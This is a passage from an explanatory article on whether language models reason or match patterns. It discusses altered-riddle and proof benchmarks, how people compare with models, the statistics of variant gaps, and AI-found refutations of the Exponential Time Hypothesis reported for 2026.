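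This supports the view that models rely heavily on specific content, but the models also had components for abstract relations. The comparison may also be flawed, because the heads that respond to content tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may disrupt more of the later processing. The researchers also switched off randomly chosen heads for comparison, but they didn't limit these to the same layers.

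Chang and colleagues' results with small models suggest that the two processes may be hard to separate even in principle. After training, the models had similar internal states for parts of a problem with the same intermediate result. In Mira's case, this would mean similar states for "3 boxes of 8" and "4 boxes of 6", as if the model had represented the number 24. The models learned these states by matching patterns, but a general procedure would need very similar ones.

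### How people do on the same edits

If people fail in the same way as models, the failure can't show that models lack an ability that people have. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, 142 people chose between two answers to everyday questions and got 71% right. Irrelevant content affected them strongly. When coffee stood on a table and someone turned on the stove, 79% correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but when the question was about stew instead, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Across the types of question, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of gemma-4-12b, the model that resembled them most. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored higher than people, at 90% and 87%, and resembled them less.

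The researchers conclude that people and models both rely on pattern matching. But readers usually expect a story to mention a stove for a reason, and may have assumed that it was heating the stew. The kiwi problem has the same ambiguity. People's errors on such questions may come partly from reasonable assumptions about what the writer meant, and these errors are weak evidence of how people would do on arithmetic with pen and paper.

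Other edits separate people from models. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 well-known riddles so that they no longer had a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. These are the average scores of nine models and 100 people, in percent:

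| | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

The models answered about 45% of the altered riddles as if they still contained a trick, and these answers made up about 91% of their errors. The altered riddles can't be harder in general, because people found them easier. The researchers also measured how well each model could complete the original riddles from their opening words. The better a model completed a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This links memorization of particular riddles to failure on their altered versions, which a gap in accuracy alone wouldn't show.

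The result supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that current models lack flexible reasoning. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, and the instructions asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised most of the altered riddles as ordinary questions. Fascendini and colleagues also kept phrases such as "How is this possible?", which suggest a trick, although these didn't mislead most people. Running the same models with extended reasoning would show whether they can't drop the familiar answer or just need time to check it.

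### Agreement between tests and with other work

If generated tests measure a general ability to reason, a model that does well on one should do well on another. ProofGrid's results show that a model's scores can differ widely between different kinds of test. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively. o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, but it was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid.

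Arkoudas and Batzoglou think abstract proofs separate strong models from weak ones more reliably because remembered knowledge helps less. Other differences could contribute, since models have had far more practice with competition problems than with ProofGrid's notation, and scores near 100% leave little room to rank them. Comparing a proof test with ordinary benchmarks also doesn't show whether two generators that alter word problems would rank models the same way. Even within DARG, models ranked differently depending on whether the problems used larger numbers or required deeper reasoning.

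Testing agreement is harder for variant gaps than for plain scores, because a gap is the difference between two scores that usually rise and fall together. If both scores vary equally between models, have a reliability of r (the share of their variation that isn't noise) and correlate at c, the reliability of the gap is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.95 and c = 0.90, the reliability of the gap is only 0.5. Half of the variation in the gaps would be noise, and the gaps from two such tests would correlate at no more than about 0.5 even if both tests measured the same thing. A low correlation between generators would therefore not prove that they measure different abilities. To show that, researchers would need many more templates and a wide range of models.

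There is little evidence on whether variant tests predict performance on other work, such as programming or research. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that o4-mini's results fit the experience of users who find models less capable than their benchmark scores suggest, but that is an impression rather than a measurement. A proper study would check whether adding the variant gap improves a prediction based on seed accuracy alone. Without that comparison, a correlation between variant results and other work might only show that better models are better at most things.

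### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof in Lean. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents another refutation, and an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for it with no human input.

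Recall can't explain these results, since there was no existing proof to copy. Matching templates without checking that they fit can't explain them either, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. This is reasoning by Mirzadeh and colleagues' own definition, with logical steps towards a goal nobody had reached before. In that sense, the general claim that language models can't reason no longer holds. Someone who thinks all reasoning is pattern matching can accept this result too, but then the patterns must be abstract enough to produce new mathematics.

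Such achievements are weak evidence of reliability. A mathematician needs only one valid proof, and checking it is much easier than finding it. A system that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500, but it would score 1% on a test that counted every attempt.

Inconsistent answers to easy questions, such as those on Humanity's First Exam, don't cast doubt on a proof that a computer has checked. A model can be capable of difficult reasoning and still make mistakes on an easy variant.

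### What each pattern of results supports

The conclusions below assume that the test items are sound, the scoring method is fair, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Each conclusion applies to the models and problems tested.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on seed items and on surface edits with new answers | Memorized answers don't explain the score. Learned templates still could. |
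| A gap for published seed items but none for new seed items altered in the same way | Familiarity with the published items raised the model's score on them. |
| Equal gaps for published and new seed items | Memory of the published items doesn't explain the gap. The edits may add difficulty, or the model may depend on details that shouldn't matter. |
| Accuracy falls with length as a constant error rate per step predicts | Ordinary slips are enough to explain the drop. The model may follow a procedure or chain templates together. |
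| Accuracy falls faster than that, with added steps as easy as the old ones | The model's method becomes less reliable on longer problems. |
| Lower accuracy on condition edits, with scattered errors | The model handles the edited problems less well. The cause is unknown. |
| Many errors on condition edits match the old method's answer, and people find the edited items no harder | The model often applies a learned method without checking that it fits. |
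| People show the same gap under the same conditions | The gap doesn't show that the model lacks an ability that people have. |
| The model solves nearly every problem at least once but often fails on repeated attempts | The model can find the solutions but isn't reliable. |
| High scores on a generator used in training, low scores on an unrelated one | The model has learned the first generator's problems. It hasn't shown a general method. |
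| High accuracy with valid steps on varied condition edits, unfamiliar structures and unrelated generators | The model has methods that work across the range of the tests. |
| A computer-checked proof of a result that nobody had proved before | The system can produce valid new reasoning. How often it does so is a separate question. |
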